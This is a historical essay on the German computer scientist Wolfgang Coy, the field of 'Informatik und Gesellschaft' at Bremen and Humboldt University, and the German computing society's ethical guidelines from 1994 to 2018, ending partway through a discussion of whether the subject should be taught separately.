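# Wolfgang Coy, "Informatik und Gesellschaft" and the professional responsibility of computer scientists

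## Computing and society at the University of Bremen, 1978 to 1996

Wolfgang Coy (born 1947) is a German computer scientist who helped make the social side of computing a subject of university teaching and research, first at the University of Bremen (1979 to 1996) and then at Humboldt University in Berlin (1996 to 2013). The subject is called *Informatik und Gesellschaft* ("computing and society"), usually shortened to IuG. Informatik is the German name for computer science, and IuG is the part of it that studies how computing and society affect each other, such as how computers change office and factory work, or who may store data about whom.

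Two associations recur in Coy's career. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German computing society, was founded in 1969 and has members from research and practice. One of its divisions deals with computing and society. The Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) is an association of computing professionals for peace and social responsibility. Coy (2018) recalled in *Kein Problem! Alles klar, oder …?* that its founding in 1984 was connected to the conduct of the GI's executive board during the debate over new nuclear missiles.

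Coy came to IuG from the technical side. According to the curriculum vitae he published at Humboldt University, he studied electrical engineering, mathematics and philosophy at the Technische Hochschule Darmstadt, received a diploma in 1972 and completed a doctorate in 1975 on the complexity of hardware tests. He then held posts in Dortmund, Kaiserslautern and Paris. Hans-Jörg Kreowski, his Bremen colleague and friend, writes in a tribute, FIfF's *Laudatio anlässlich der Verleihung der Weizenbaum-Medaille 2018 an Wolfgang Coy* (2018), that Coy's main field in those years was theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can compute and with what resources. In 1979 Coy accepted a chair at Bremen.

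### Informatik before Bremen

Informatik was still new to German universities when Bremen began to plan its own degree in the subject. Coy's *Defining Discipline*, an English-language history that cites work up to 1997, dates the first official use of the word to July 1968, when the federal research minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, opened a conference in Berlin. Between 1970 and 1975 a federal programme paid for fifty working groups.

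The word *Informatik* came from the French *informatique*. In 1967 the Académie française defined *informatique* as the science of the rational treatment of information, and added that information supports human knowledge and communication in technical, economic and social fields. The German founders of the discipline adopted the word without this addition. Their teaching was close to American computer science and drew heavily on mathematics and electrical engineering, the fields many of them came from.

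Coy thought that the founders had defined their subject mainly by exclusion, for reasons of university politics, because they wanted independence from their old faculties. They left out business data processing, although companies and public offices were asking for graduates who could run it, and they left out the study of organisations, teamwork and working conditions. Coy called the result an "application gap". In the first curriculum, which nearly all departments adopted, computing proper filled only 18 of 80 weekly hours, added up over the first two years, and 24 of 72 in the next two. Coy took this as a sign of how much the founders had shut out. By the time he gave this account, he had been on the other side of the quarrel for some twenty years.

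### The Bremen degree

The University of Bremen opened in October 1971 as a reform university. Its founders wanted teaching and research to keep their social purpose in view, and students to learn more through projects than through lectures and final examinations. Streibl (2018), in *»Informatik und Gesellschaft« an der Universität Bremen*, traces the Informatik degree from that year, when the planning commission for the natural sciences set up a subcommittee on computing. In its first paper, the subcommittee warned that Informatik rests on the most advanced technology of its day, and that planners spellbound by the machinery would design a streamlined, technocratic degree.

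The subcommittee reported in April 1973, and on 2 May the university's senate voted to create the degree. A second commission then argued for years about the degree's contents. Teaching began in the winter semester of 1978/79, before the commission finished the final version of its report in July 1979. The commission complained in the preface that Informatik drew most of its problems from fields of application yet treated the applications as a sideline to the "real" subject.

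The commission divided the degree into three strands: the systematic content of the discipline, its applications, and what it called the analysis of professional practice (*Berufspraxisanalyse*). This third strand was to give students enough social science to judge what data processing can and cannot do, and to examine the conditions under which they would themselves work. The examination rules listed its topics:

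- the social function of information-processing technology
- the social function of work
- the working conditions, social position and political behaviour of technical staff, computer scientists in particular
- trends in the computer market and in the market for computing specialists
- the social consequences of automation and their control, including the protection of employees against rationalisation
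- information law, meaning data protection

The list is typical of the 1970s in its focus on work. It covers graduates both as people whose programs will change other people's jobs and as employees with interests of their own. Frieder Nake, who had taught at Bremen since 1972, later recalled that critics in that decade saw the computer as a means of rationalisation controlled by state and capital. He thought the question shifted in the first half of the 1980s to how to design technology in a socially acceptable way, and that the trade unions made the same shift.

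The plans met heavy resistance outside Bremen, notably from the association of computing faculties (the Fakultätentag) and the GI's committee on education. Existing degrees elsewhere deliberately left out the social conditions of computing and relied on graduates to learn about them at work. This made some sense because students don't yet have a workplace to learn from, but employers have little reason to teach new staff how to assess what automation does to the workforce. Klaus-Peter Löhr, who taught computing at Bremen from 1978 to 1985, wrote in 1988 that information technology was full of social dynamite and short of competent people who gave it any thought.

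Volker Claus, a professor at Dortmund, had been one of several outside assessors of the new degree. Looking back in 1988, he credited the Bremen planners with working the criticism, some of it harsh, into the programme while keeping its distinctive features: the built-in applications, the social effects and the project study. His verdict deserves some weight because he had watched the process closely, but he was hardly a hostile judge. His own department had an IuG section, and Bremen drew some of its first part-time teachers from there.

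In its first full form, which Jürgen Friedrich described in 1988, the compulsory IuG teaching consisted of three courses, normally taken in the first three semesters. The first was an introduction that covered the history, philosophy and economic setting of computing, then examined applications in firms, public administration, leisure and the military from the standpoint of different interests. The second dealt with protection against rationalisation and the design of humane computer work, and the third with data protection. The degree later included a seminar on professional practice, with case studies and company visits. The compulsory student projects were supposed to connect this teaching to technical work. Löhr observed that a purely technical project can be useful. The IuG courses gave students a reason to ask who would use the system and how it would affect them.

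A revision of the examination rules in 1993 cut the three IuG courses to two, and the reform of 2002/03 left one. In the mid-1990s the teachers tried to run the introductory course as a computer-supported simulation game about the port of Bremen, but gave it up because the clumsy software got in the way of the subject. In the ordinary format, lectures set out the subject systematically and students gave talks in small exercise groups. Although IuG was compulsory, many students concluded that they could pass without the lectures. For them, it consisted of the exercise group and, above all, their own talk. Streibl notes that this was true regardless of who was lecturing.

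### Coy's part in it

Planning for the degree began eight years before Coy arrived, and the first students also started before him. The provisional study guide of September 1978 already contained the analysis of professional practice, including the legal topics, so compulsory IuG at Bremen was not his idea. Kreowski says he played a leading part in building up the degree with the very few colleagues of the early years, which is easy to believe, since the department had to produce a complete programme almost from nothing.

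Others did most of the IuG teaching. In the 1980s the central courses lay mainly with the professors Klaus Haefner, Wilhelm Steinmüller and Jürgen Friedrich and with two part-time lecturers, Ulrich Briefs and Alfred Büllesbach. Friedrich came to Bremen in 1986 to take the first professorship for IuG in the German-speaking countries, a priority for which Streibl cites Coy himself. (Streibl has his own loyalties here. Friedrich brought him to Bremen, and he dedicated the article to Friedrich's memory.)

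Coy's chair was in Informatik, and he moved from theory towards computer architecture, software engineering, graphics and artificial intelligence to meet the department's needs. In 1988 he published a textbook on how computers are built and how they work. From 1989 his research group and those of Kreowski and Nake formed a joint laboratory for image processing and graphics. Alongside this work he wrote books on computing and society. A long essay of 1985 placed industrial robots in a line of attempts since the Renaissance at a "second creation", and in 1989 he and L. Bonsiepen published a critique of expert systems. He made his most distinctive contribution of the Bremen years outside the degree, through the GI.

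### A theory of computer science

At the end of 1988 Coy started a working group in the GI's division on computing and society, and at about the same time he became the division's speaker. Dirk Siefkes, a theoretical computer scientist at the Technical University of Berlin and a member of the group, gives this account in *Mein Weg zu einer ökologischen Orientierung in der Informatik* (2012), a reprint of a 1995 article. Nake, Rolf and Siefkes (2001), in *Informatik*, say the group started in 1989. The federal research ministry funded the work as a "discourse project" until 1992.

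Coy's group wanted a *Theorie der Informatik* (theory of computer science), an account of what kind of science computing is and what it does in the world. The term is easily confused with theoretical computer science, a branch of mathematics concerned with proving theorems about algorithms and formal languages. The group's theory was closer to the philosophy and history of a science, except that practitioners were to write it and use it in their work.

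Coy (1989) opened the debate with *Brauchen wir eine Theorie der Informatik?* ("Do We Need a Theory of Computer Science?"), an article in the GI's journal *Informatik-Spektrum*. Three years later he placed a lightly revised version at the start of the group's book, *Sichtweisen der Informatik* ("Ways of Seeing Computer Science"), and changed the title from a question to a demand, *Für eine Theorie der Informatik!* ("For a Theory of Computer Science!") (Coy, 1992). It starts from the software crisis, the common name since the late 1960s for the trouble with large programs that arrive late, cost too much and disappoint in use. Engbring (2003) quotes the central passages in *Informatik im Herstellungs- und Nutzungskontext*, a dissertation on the teaching of IuG.

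Coy wrote that the crisis was still largely unsolved. He thought its cause probably lay more in the discipline's lack of reflection on how technical design and social effects influence each other than in mathematical or technical defects in software design methods.

Coy then said that the subject of Informatik is, above all, work. Computer scientists analyse and reorganise work using information technology, support or replace it with machines, and develop the hardware, software and combined systems for these purposes. In his account, Informatik is therefore the science of the instrumental use of information technology, and its instruments shape the social relation of people to their work.

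Mathematics covers only part of that subject. A proof can establish that a program meets its specification. Suppose a hospital buys a program that draws up the nurses' rota and has been proved correct. If the specification leaves out the informal swaps by which the ward copes with illness, the correct program will make the ward run worse, and no further proof will show why. In *Defining Discipline*, Coy used a distinction drawn by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who separated the "correctness problem", whether the program does what the specification demands, from the "pleasantness problem", whether it is adequate for the people who use it. Dijkstra wanted a firewall between the two. This separation is attractive because questions of correctness have exact answers. Coy held that in most applications nobody can keep the two problems apart, because the way people use a system is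 part of the system, and that computer scientists are responsible for both.

Siefkes reached a similar conclusion from his work in logic. He argued that programmers rationalise social systems by turning mental processes into machine processes. He concluded that they must understand the changes they cause, and that this requires psychology, sociology, linguistics and history as well as mathematics.

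Coy doubted that engineering practice could fill the gap instead. He regarded the development of programming languages, for instance, as still an art or craft that sometimes produced convincing results but had no solid theoretical basis beyond logic and mathematics. Engbring gives a more detailed reason. A civil engineer can test steel in a laboratory without knowing which bridge it is for, but software has no comparable material. Like a text, it makes sense only in its context. Software comes in versions because users often discover what they need from a program after they start using it.

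A theory of computer science should therefore describe the discipline's concepts, methods and possible uses, and help determine its place among the sciences.

Coy's argument depends mostly on his diagnosis of the software crisis, which he offered as probable. Someone who blames failed projects on poor technical methods can agree that social effects matter and still see no use for a theory of the whole discipline. The argument also has a gap, because such a theory is only one way to help designers who reflect too little on the effects of their systems. Software engineers had already found others, such as involving users in the design and building prototypes for them to try, and these methods deal with much of what goes wrong in the hospital example. Coy's case for a theory is stronger on narrower grounds, because these methods provide neither a view of the discipline as a whole nor any reason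 to question a project's purpose.

### What the group left unsettled

The 1992 book had seven editors: Coy, Nake, Siefkes, Jörg-Martin Pflüger, Arno Rolf, Jürgen Seetzen and Reinhard Stransfeld. Its four parts covered the foundations of a theory, computers and work, culture and anthropology, and ethics and responsibility. The contributors disagreed about what a theory should be about. Nake stayed close to Coy and described computing as the mechanisation of mental labour. Pflüger wanted to start from culture, and asked how communication and decision-making change when computers require people to spell everything out. Rolf and Walter Volpert argued over the role of design. In the part on ethics, Schefe (1992) discussed the problem of giving computer scientists' work any ethical foundation in *Theorie oder Aufklärung?*.

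By the time of *Defining Discipline*, Coy had come to think that viewing the computer as an automaton or machine was too narrow, and that networks had turned computers from tools into media. His 1989 definition, which refers to instruments and emphasizes work, fits poorly with this later view.

Critics focused on the variety. Bernd Lutterbeck and colleagues wrote in 2001 that the book had abandoned the search for the one correct theory. They welcomed this because it made room for the questions of the internet age, but said it had also opened a Pandora's box in which anything goes. Britta Schinzel, who held the IuG chair at Freiburg, added that computer scientists who adopt the viewpoint of another discipline need training in it. Without that training, people in the other discipline see the attempt as annexation, and fellow computer scientists may fear that their own subject is dissolving.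 Engbring, who quotes both, complained that he could find hardly anything in the debate that would give a designer reason to build a system differently.

In April 2001 Nake, Rolf and Siefkes invited 35 people to Heppenheim, south of Frankfurt, to ask the question again. Their invitation described the 1992 book as a stocktaking that had stressed the variety of theoretical justifications. They wanted a theory that would examine what computer scientists do, why they do it and why they sometimes fail to act, but again did not expect a definition of the discipline. Nake and colleagues also observed that many people once active in IuG, which they called a diffuse field, had moved into specialities such as business, media or environmental informatics. The meeting split into three groups, on computing as culture, as a science of signs and as design, so participants were again divided by viewpoint,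 though along different lines.

The sharpest criticism came from an insider, Siefkes (2007), who argued in *Theorie der Informatik zwischen den Stühlen* that the title "Ways of Seeing" played down the conflict between the science and its applications, as if these were merely two angles on one object. He wrote that the book had not raised this conflict, let alone worked on it, and he traced it to the opposition between the people who develop systems and the people who have to use them. In his judgement, two further meetings in 2002 and 2003 and a working group in 2006 produced promising approaches to mediating between the two but did not reach the goal, and a theory of computer science was still being developed on this central point.

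Kreowski, by contrast, writes in his tribute that Coy's initiative has given computing a foundation in the philosophy of science that complements the mathematical one. Siefkes's report is more credible, because he had worked on the project for almost twenty years and had every reason to want it to succeed. Clasen concludes in *Riskante Kalküle*, a Hamburg dissertation, that the attempt of 1992 also had no great impact on the rest of the discipline. IuG was doing rather better as a university subject. Friedrich counted at least six Informatik degrees with their own IuG staff in 1992, and at least as many other universities that offered courses more or less regularly.

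## The ethical guidelines of the German computing society, 1984 to 2018

### The missile debate and the founding of FIfF

While Bremen was still building its degree, computer scientists across West Germany began to argue about their part in the arms race. NATO had decided to station new medium-range nuclear missiles and cruise missiles in the country, and in 1983 millions of people protested with petitions, blockades and human chains. Around the same time, US President Ronald Reagan announced plans for a missile defence in space.

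In his 2018 speech accepting FIfF's Weizenbaum Medal, Coy said that the GI's governing council, the Präsidium, had declared ethical questions outside its remit during this debate. He said that computer scientists founded FIfF in response, and that nobody can now establish how far the council represented the members' views.

Streibl (2009), in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V.*, a history for the association's 25th anniversary, gives the GI no role in the association's founding. The founders met in Bonn on 2 June 1984 because they were worried about the growing ties between information technology and armament. In the summer of 1983 computer scientists had already warned against "programmed nuclear war", and local peace groups had formed, including one in Bremen's department. The founders took an American association, Computer Professionals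 for Social Responsibility, as their model. Two of its representatives, Alan Borning and the computer critic Joseph Weizenbaum, attended the meeting.

Streibl's omission of the council proves little, since he was writing a short tribute for Kreowski's sixtieth birthday, not a study of the GI. But his chronology weakens Coy's explanation. West German doctors, teachers and psychologists formed peace associations in 1982, and natural scientists followed in 1983, none of them prompted by the GI's council. Computer scientists would probably have organised even without the council's refusal. The refusal, if Coy remembered it correctly after 34 years, better explains why they organised outside the GI.

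The breach between FIfF and the GI was never complete, and nearly all FIfF members remained in the GI. In 1994 Coy, as speaker of the GI's division on computing and society, brought greetings to FIfF's annual conference and urged FIfF to remain a political watchdog. By then the GI was adopting its own ethical guidelines.

### From a working group to three sets of guidelines

Other technical societies had published ethical principles earlier. The German engineers' association, the VDI, published a "confession of the engineer" a few years after the Second World War. Under it, engineers were to put the honour of their profession above purely economic advantage. Coy found the language quaint but saw the text as a serious attempt to come to terms with a war fought by technical means. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the large American computing society, had a code of professional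 conduct from 1972.

In *Wo sind die Grenzen des verantwortbaren Computereinsatzes?*, published in the GI's journal *Informatik-Spektrum*, Floyd (1985) asked where the limits of responsible computer use lie. Two years later, at the request of some members and with the council's consent, the GI set up a working group. Coy remembered its name as "Computing and Responsibility", which was the title of the paper it produced, *Informatik und Verantwortung* (Rödiger, Coy and colleagues, 1989). The group itself signed as the working group on the limits of a responsible use of information technology. This wording is so close to Floyd's that the group may well have taken its question from her.

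The paper had fourteen authors. Coy is listed second, but the names after Karl-Heinz Rödiger are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't show how much he contributed. Another author, Walter Volpert, joined the debate about a theory of computer science soon afterwards. Coy considered it a leap forward that the GI could take up the subject at all, and credited its division on computing and society with making this possible.

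It was not obvious that the result should be a code. The 1991 article *Zehn Gebote für die Informatik?* ("Ten Commandments for Computing?") refers in its subtitle to the difficulty of justifying an ethics for computer scientists.

The GI published a draft in 1993 and adopted the guidelines in 1994. It then asked its members whether they agreed, and Coy recalled perhaps 20 votes against and hundreds in favour. Because the society later counted about 20,000 members, the vote shows that few objected but doesn't establish that most supported the text. Rödiger and Wilhelm discussed the guidelines in the GI's journal in *Zu den Ethischen Leitlinien der Gesellschaft für Informatik* (1996). Rödiger was first author of the 1989 paper, and Rudolf Wilhelm had written a doctoral thesis on professional ethics in computing.

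The GI revised the text in 2004, thoroughly by Coy's account, and again in 2018. Over these years a specialist group on computing and ethics formed within the society, and its members did most of the drafting for the third version with the GI's president, Hannes Federrath. They worked through 150 comments from an online discussion. Federrath and Stefan Ullrich, a former student of Coy's, then spent a whole evening taking the council through the text. The president of the Swiss computing society sat in the specialist group while his society revised its guidelines. Don Gotterbarn of the ACM, which was also revising its code, asked the Germans in detail about their work.

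Coy took part in all three versions. He told the FIfF audience that the work on ethics had left him somewhat exhausted, but he was very satisfied with the outcome. He called his later article on the subject, Coy (2019), in *Die ethischen Leitlinien der GI*, "a long road (to the third version)".

Sources disagree on the date of the last adoption. The printed guidelines are dated 29 June 2018, and the University of Oldenburg's *Ethical guidelines* (2019) gives the same date for the council's decision. The abstract of a conference poster, *The German Informatics Society's new Ethical Guidelines* (2019), gives 28 June. Coy told his audience in late September that the council had given its final approval "this week".

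The decision dates from June, because slides from the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2018) dated July already contain all twelve articles. Coy may have been thinking of a last round of editing in September, which would fit his remark that the council made small final changes. It would also explain why a few words differ between the slides, where members "take into account" (*berücksichtigt*) the relevant law, and the printed text, where they "observe" (*beachtet*) it. Alternatively, somebody may have made the slides from an older draft.

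### The twelve articles

In the preamble, the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2018) says it wants conflicts of professional ethics to become a matter for joint reflection and action. It offers the guidelines to everyone who designs, produces, runs or uses IT systems, including non-members. Members commit to acting on the values behind the German constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, above all human dignity.

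The guidelines also promote two rights from German constitutional law. The right to informational self-determination gives people a say in the use of data about them. The Federal Constitutional Court formulated it in December 1983, when it stopped a national census during the missile protests. The second right protects the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems. The court recognised it only in 2008, so the earlier versions could not have included it.

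The first four articles are about competence:

- **Article 1** covers technical knowledge. Members keep up with the state of their field and criticise it constructively.
- **Article 2** extends this to the field of application. Members must be able to understand what a system has to do there, which takes a willingness to understand the rights, needs and interests of the people affected.
- **Article 3** deals with the law, which members know, observe and help to shape.
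- **Article 4** concerns judgement. Members question their own actions and those of their group, and recognise the limits of their judgement.

Article 2 contains much of what Coy argued in 1989. The programmer in the hospital rota example meets Article 1 but not Article 2.

Articles 5 and 6 commit members to socially acceptable working conditions and to organisations in which people can take responsibility, individually and together. The Bremen planners of the 1970s had a similar concern, but they also spoke of protection against rationalisation, which the articles don't mention. Under Article 7, teachers of computing are to encourage critical thinking, prepare students for their responsibility and set an example, and students are to demand this of them. Under Article 8, researchers are to follow good scientific practice, be open about conflicts of interest and discuss the effects of their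 own work.

Article 9, on civil courage, makes the strongest demand. Members should defend human dignity even where laws, contracts or other norms do not require it or run counter to it. This also applies when their duty to a client conflicts with their responsibility to other people. In justified exceptional cases, it can include telling the public about wrongdoing.

Article 10 makes members responsible for the social effects of their work and obliges them to use their influence on the design, marketing and further development of systems. Article 11 concerns the participation of those affected. In Article 12 the GI encourages its members to follow the guidelines and promises to try to mediate conflicts.

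### What changed in 2018

The text in force before 2018 had separate parts for members in general, members in management, members in teaching and research, and the GI itself. The 2018 text drops this division and addresses nearly everything to the individual member. The effect varies by article.

The demand for civil courage grew stronger. It previously appeared in the part on the GI, which encouraged its members to act with courage when their duties conflicted. Under the 2018 text, members themselves are to act, if necessary against the law, and may have to go public.

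The new wording on surveillance applies to more people but requires less of them. Under the old text, managers were expected to involve the people affected in the design of a system, and to allow no monitoring technology without informing and involving them. Article 11 now obliges every member to work towards appropriate participation, especially for systems that can be used to influence, control or monitor people. If a company wanted to record its employees' keystrokes without telling them, a manager who permitted this would have broken a clear rule in the old text. Under the new one, a member who speaks against the plan in a meeting and is overruled has arguably done enough. But the new article also applies to the programmer who builds the tool, whom the old rule for managers did not cover.

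The GI reduced its own obligations. It had committed itself to mediating in conflicts and to starting and supporting interdisciplinary debate about the ethical problems of computing. It now commits only to trying to mediate, and it makes debate with the public a task for each member.

Coy attributed the revisions to the growth of the field. In an interview for an anniversary brochure from the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2019), he said that the first version had concentrated on members' professional situation, especially in research and teaching. As computing spread to almost every part of society, he said, the field's responsibility grew, and the guidelines had to be updated cautiously but regularly. His account fits the broader scope of Article 11, but it does not explain why the society dropped a rule against secret monitoring when monitoring had become much easier.

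The official English translation is weaker than the German text. The German Informatics Society (2018) left out the sentence on telling the public about wrongdoing, which is the boldest in the document, and the one on what students should demand of their teachers. It also translated the German observation that research comes up against limits as the claim that research "breaches boundaries".

The Gesellschaft für Informatik does not appear to have amended the guidelines since 2018. Its 2023 guideline on good scientific practice still cites the 2018 content of Article 8.

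### Guidelines without sanctions

Members of the ACM accept an obligation to follow its code when they join, and the 2018 version also serves as a basis for action against violations. Coy said that the British Computer Society (BCS), a chartered professional body that he mistakenly called a kind of trade union, can expel members. Those it expelled used to be barred from certain jobs, for instance in the public sector, but he was unsure whether this still held. He said the GI cannot oblige its members to follow a code.

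Under the bylaws of the German Informatics Society (2020), the board may exclude a member for good cause after a hearing, in particular for a breach of the constitution. The constitution commits members to freedom, tolerance, integrity and dignity, so a member who built something that seriously violated these values could lose their membership. But the bylaws describe the ethical guidelines as "orientation" and as a contribution to public debate, so breaking one of the twelve articles is not in itself a ground for exclusion. The society would gain little from stricter rules as long as people can work as programmers in Germany without belonging to it.

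Such guidelines are easy to criticise because nothing enforces them. In the preamble the members commit themselves to complying with the text, but nothing happens to a member who ignores it, and an employer can safely disregard it too. Federrath himself warned in the anniversary brochure that ethical guidelines must not degenerate into a fig leaf. An article in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), whose author had searched systematically for guidelines on ethical software development for AlgorithmWatch, complained similarly that companies talk a great deal and put little into practice. The article added that treating the debate as new lets companies off too lightly, because people have long discussed corporate social responsibility.

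Coy replied that the guidelines were meant to get people to practise arguing about ethical conflicts, and never as Ten Commandments. From 2009 the specialist group supplied short cases for this practice. In the Gesellschaft für Informatik's 2015 brochure *Informatik und Gesellschaft*, the group had said that it wanted to be a thorn that provokes controversy and did not see itself as the highest ethical authority. The 2018 preamble also rejects rigid rules for moral conduct.

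This position makes practical sense because a society that punishes people has to say exactly what for, and most of the twelve articles are far too open-ended for that. No tribunal could decide whether a programmer had done enough under Article 10 to improve "local and global living conditions". A code fit for a tribunal would have to be narrower, and it would probably concentrate on offences such as fraud or breach of confidence, which the law already covers. It would leave out questions such as whether to work on a weapons system at all, even though these set off the dispute of 1984.

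But the reply addresses only punishment, and protecting members is a harder problem. A member who follows Article 9 and makes an employer's wrongdoing public may lose their job and face a lawsuit, yet Article 12 offers only an attempt at mediation by the GI. Mediation helps when both sides want to keep working together, which is unlikely by that stage. The society therefore expects the most courage from its members in situations where it can help them least. Discussion may help people decide whether to speak out, but it does not cover their legal costs.

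In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether one such code, the ACM's, affects decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short descriptions of ethical decisions at work. Some participants were told to consider the code, while a control group was not. The researchers found no effect on the answers of either the students or the developers. Hagendorff (2019), who compared ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence and examined how far people follow them in practice, was similarly sceptical.

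Participants read the code only once, on paper, with nothing of their own at stake, so the experiment could not show the effects of years of membership or the threat of expulsion. Even so, the finding that reading the ACM's binding code changed so little is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve the GI's guidelines by making them more like it. It is less of a problem for Coy, who did not expect much from reading. He thought that people come to understand an ethical conflict only by discussing it with others, and the experiment included no discussion.

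His position makes the guidelines depend on somebody organising the discussion, and universities are the obvious place for it. Kunau and Kienle (2022), in *Die ethischen Leitlinien der GI als Rahmen für Informatik und Gesellschaft*, describe a bachelor's course in computing and society at the Fachhochschule Dortmund that follows the guidelines and had by then run for seven semesters. Its students do much more than read the guidelines once, but someone would have to follow them into their jobs to find out whether they act differently at work.

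## The Humboldt University chair and the case for a separate subject, 1996 to today

### The group and its partners

In 1996 Coy moved to Humboldt University in Berlin to head a group called *Informatik in Bildung und Gesellschaft* ("computing in education and society"). The group's report for that year, also titled *Informatik in Bildung und Gesellschaft*, lists two researchers besides Coy and one vacant post. One was Lena Bonsiepen, who had written the critique of expert systems with Coy. Christian Dahme and Heidi Schelhowe had joined by the next report (1997).

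The word "Education" in the group's name referred to a second duty. The group taught future school teachers as well as students on the full computing degree, and Schelhowe sat on the commission for Berlin's computing syllabus in lower secondary schools. Its members also helped with ordinary teaching. In the winter of 1997/98 they ran the introductory course for first-semester students and made Java the first programming language students learned.

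*Teaching activities at Humboldt University*, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's list of Coy's courses, covers his teaching up to the winter of 2001/02. He lectured regularly on digital media and on computing in the information society, usually for four hours a week plus two hours of exercises. From 2000 he also gave a two-hour lecture on computing and society for students in the first half of the degree. He taught seminars on the history of computing, cryptography and the limits of formalisation.

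Coy taught several seminars with colleagues from the humanities. He and Thomas Macho, from cultural studies, taught on the digitalisation of time and later on the limits of science. He joined the art historian Horst Bredekamp and Bernd Mahr of the Technical University to discuss what an image is and how computers construct one. The group also worked with the media theorist Friedrich Kittler, the new gender studies programme and the German Historical Museum. Coy edited *HyperKult* (1997), a book on the history and theory of digital media, with Martin Warnke of Lüneburg and Christoph Tholen of Kassel.

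The Bremen planners had started from work and rationalisation, but little of that is left in these course titles. Coy's teaching had moved towards media and culture, though he had not dropped the earlier subject altogether. In 1996 he spoke at a conference of the metalworkers' union, IG Metall, and helped to run a doctoral programme for the trade unions' Hans Böckler Foundation.

### The Turing galaxy

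The move followed from his changed view of the computer. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan had used the phrase "Gutenberg galaxy" for the culture that grew up around the printed book. Coy called its successor the Turing galaxy, after Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1936 described a universal machine that could carry out any computation someone can program. In *The Contest of Faculties*, a chapter on cybernetics and Informatik, Coy traced the computer's path from calculator to office tool to networked medium. Texts, films and music differ in origin and use, but a computer can store, process and distribute all of them as binary numbers. Because a networked computer can handle media that a printing press can't, Coy expected it to take over the place of print, and he described this shift as still under way.

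From 1996 to 2000 the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded a project on what this meant for knowledge, with researchers at five universities. They started from the idea that each nation had developed its own order of knowledge, mainly around text and print, and that global networks were replacing these orders with a single one. Coy's group was to work out the technical conditions of the new order. The technical half of this idea has held up well, but the political half is more doubtful, because a common format doesn't determine who may copy, sell or suppress what people send in it, and states still make those rules. Coy was concerned with that question too, and his course list ended with the motto "Censorship is self-incurred immaturity!", a play on Kant's definition of enlightenment.

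### The argument of 2001

Coy explained what he thought the subject was for in a short essay, *Weder vollständig noch widerspruchsfrei* ("Neither Complete nor Free of Contradiction"), which FIfF's journal published in 2001 and reprinted in its year of the Weizenbaum Medal (Coy, 2018). He began by saying that to hand a task to a computer, people have to state it in strictly formal terms, free of its context. This was fairly easy while computers only did numerical calculations. As computing moved further into industry and everyday life, tasks became vaguer and depended more on context, by which Coy meant the legal, economic, political and practical conditions under which a task arises.

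Banks, for instance, have their own rounding rules, and ordinary binary arithmetic suits them badly because most decimal fractions have no exact binary form. A computer may store 1.005 euros as a number slightly below 1.005, so a program that rounds to the nearest cent produces 1.00 where the bank's rule requires 1.01. Binary-coded decimal arithmetic works better for banks because it stores each decimal digit separately. The controller for a car's anti-lock brakes has to react within a fixed maximum time, since a correct result is useless once the wheel has locked. In both cases, a programmer who knows only the mathematical task will choose the wrong method. Coy added that the legal, political and above all economic constraints are probably the tightest.

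He then argued that the teaching of computing had concentrated on formal knowledge and largely ignored such constraints. He made exceptions for computing time and memory, which theorists study in great detail, but these are conditions inside the machine. Otherwise, courses trained students to value rules, explicitness, correctness, completeness and decidability. Students learned the separate parts of the profession, but nobody helped them put the parts together.

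As a result, Coy thought, graduates were poorly prepared for conflicts. Mathematicians exclude contradictions because in classical logic a single one makes every statement provable. Outside the formal system, conflicts are normal, and Coy, alluding to Hegel, regarded them as the source of progress. A hospital may want every doctor to be able to open every patient's file in an emergency, while its patients want as few people as possible to read theirs. Both wishes are reasonable, and no algorithm finds the one best way to satisfy them. Someone has to recognise the conflict, analyse it and make a value judgement. Coy wanted students to practise this, and he demanded, as a minimum, that every computing department introduce IuG as an independent subject.

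Coy's two technical examples support the first step much better than the last. A rounding rule and a maximum reaction time are contexts that an engineer can write into a specification, and courses on numerical methods or real-time systems can teach them without IuG. The case for a new subject must rest on contexts like the hospital's, where people disagree about what the specification should be. He named this kind of constraint but gave no example of it.

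He also cited employers' complaints, made for more than a decade, that graduates communicated badly and had too little practice in teamwork. Employers' support was useful to a small subject but unreliable, because a department can teach teamwork through ordinary software projects, and a company that wants better team players doesn't necessarily want staff who question the purpose of the project. Coy was aware of the difference and added tasks that employers had not asked for, namely critical judgement and reflection on computing as a whole.

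### Debates, stories and surveys

Examination rules more or less forced the subject into the usual lectures, exercises and seminars, but Coy wanted to use them differently. Many students and teachers of computing were not used to discussing questions without a single solution, so he recommended topical issues clearly linked to computing, where students could apply their technical knowledge. Students might well reach different judgements, as might their teachers, and they would have to learn to tolerate that.

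Coy's group had borrowed a kind of public hearing from the lawyers. Students debated a current controversy in information technology, with one side assigned to argue for and the other against. Assigning the roles matters because students who have to defend a position they reject must look for the best reasons for it. Coy made a more modest claim, calling the method good training in presenting, listening and judging. The group later developed a different form of discussion, based on short ethical cases.

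He also suggested that students do their own research by interviewing experts, surveying the people affected by a system, or exploring the internet somewhat as an ethnographer would. Lecturers could occasionally present a problem as a story, which he said had worked well. All this takes time, and in a footnote he complained that one or two seminars in a whole degree, each reduced to a talk with questions, were too little. That is close to what compulsory IuG had become for many students in Bremen.

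The essay's title alludes to the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic always leaves some statements undecided. Coy joked that correct teaching will likewise never be complete, and that lively teaching will always meet with *Widerspruch*, which means both "contradiction" and "objection".

### A separate subject or a part of every course

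Some of Coy's colleagues objected that IuG would become superfluous if all other courses paid enough attention to social questions. The objection has considerable merit. A lecturer who explains access rights in databases can discuss data protection in the same hour, when students know enough to see what is technically possible. Students also notice what their department treats as central. If social questions come up only in a separate course, students may conclude that the rest of computing has nothing to do with such questions.

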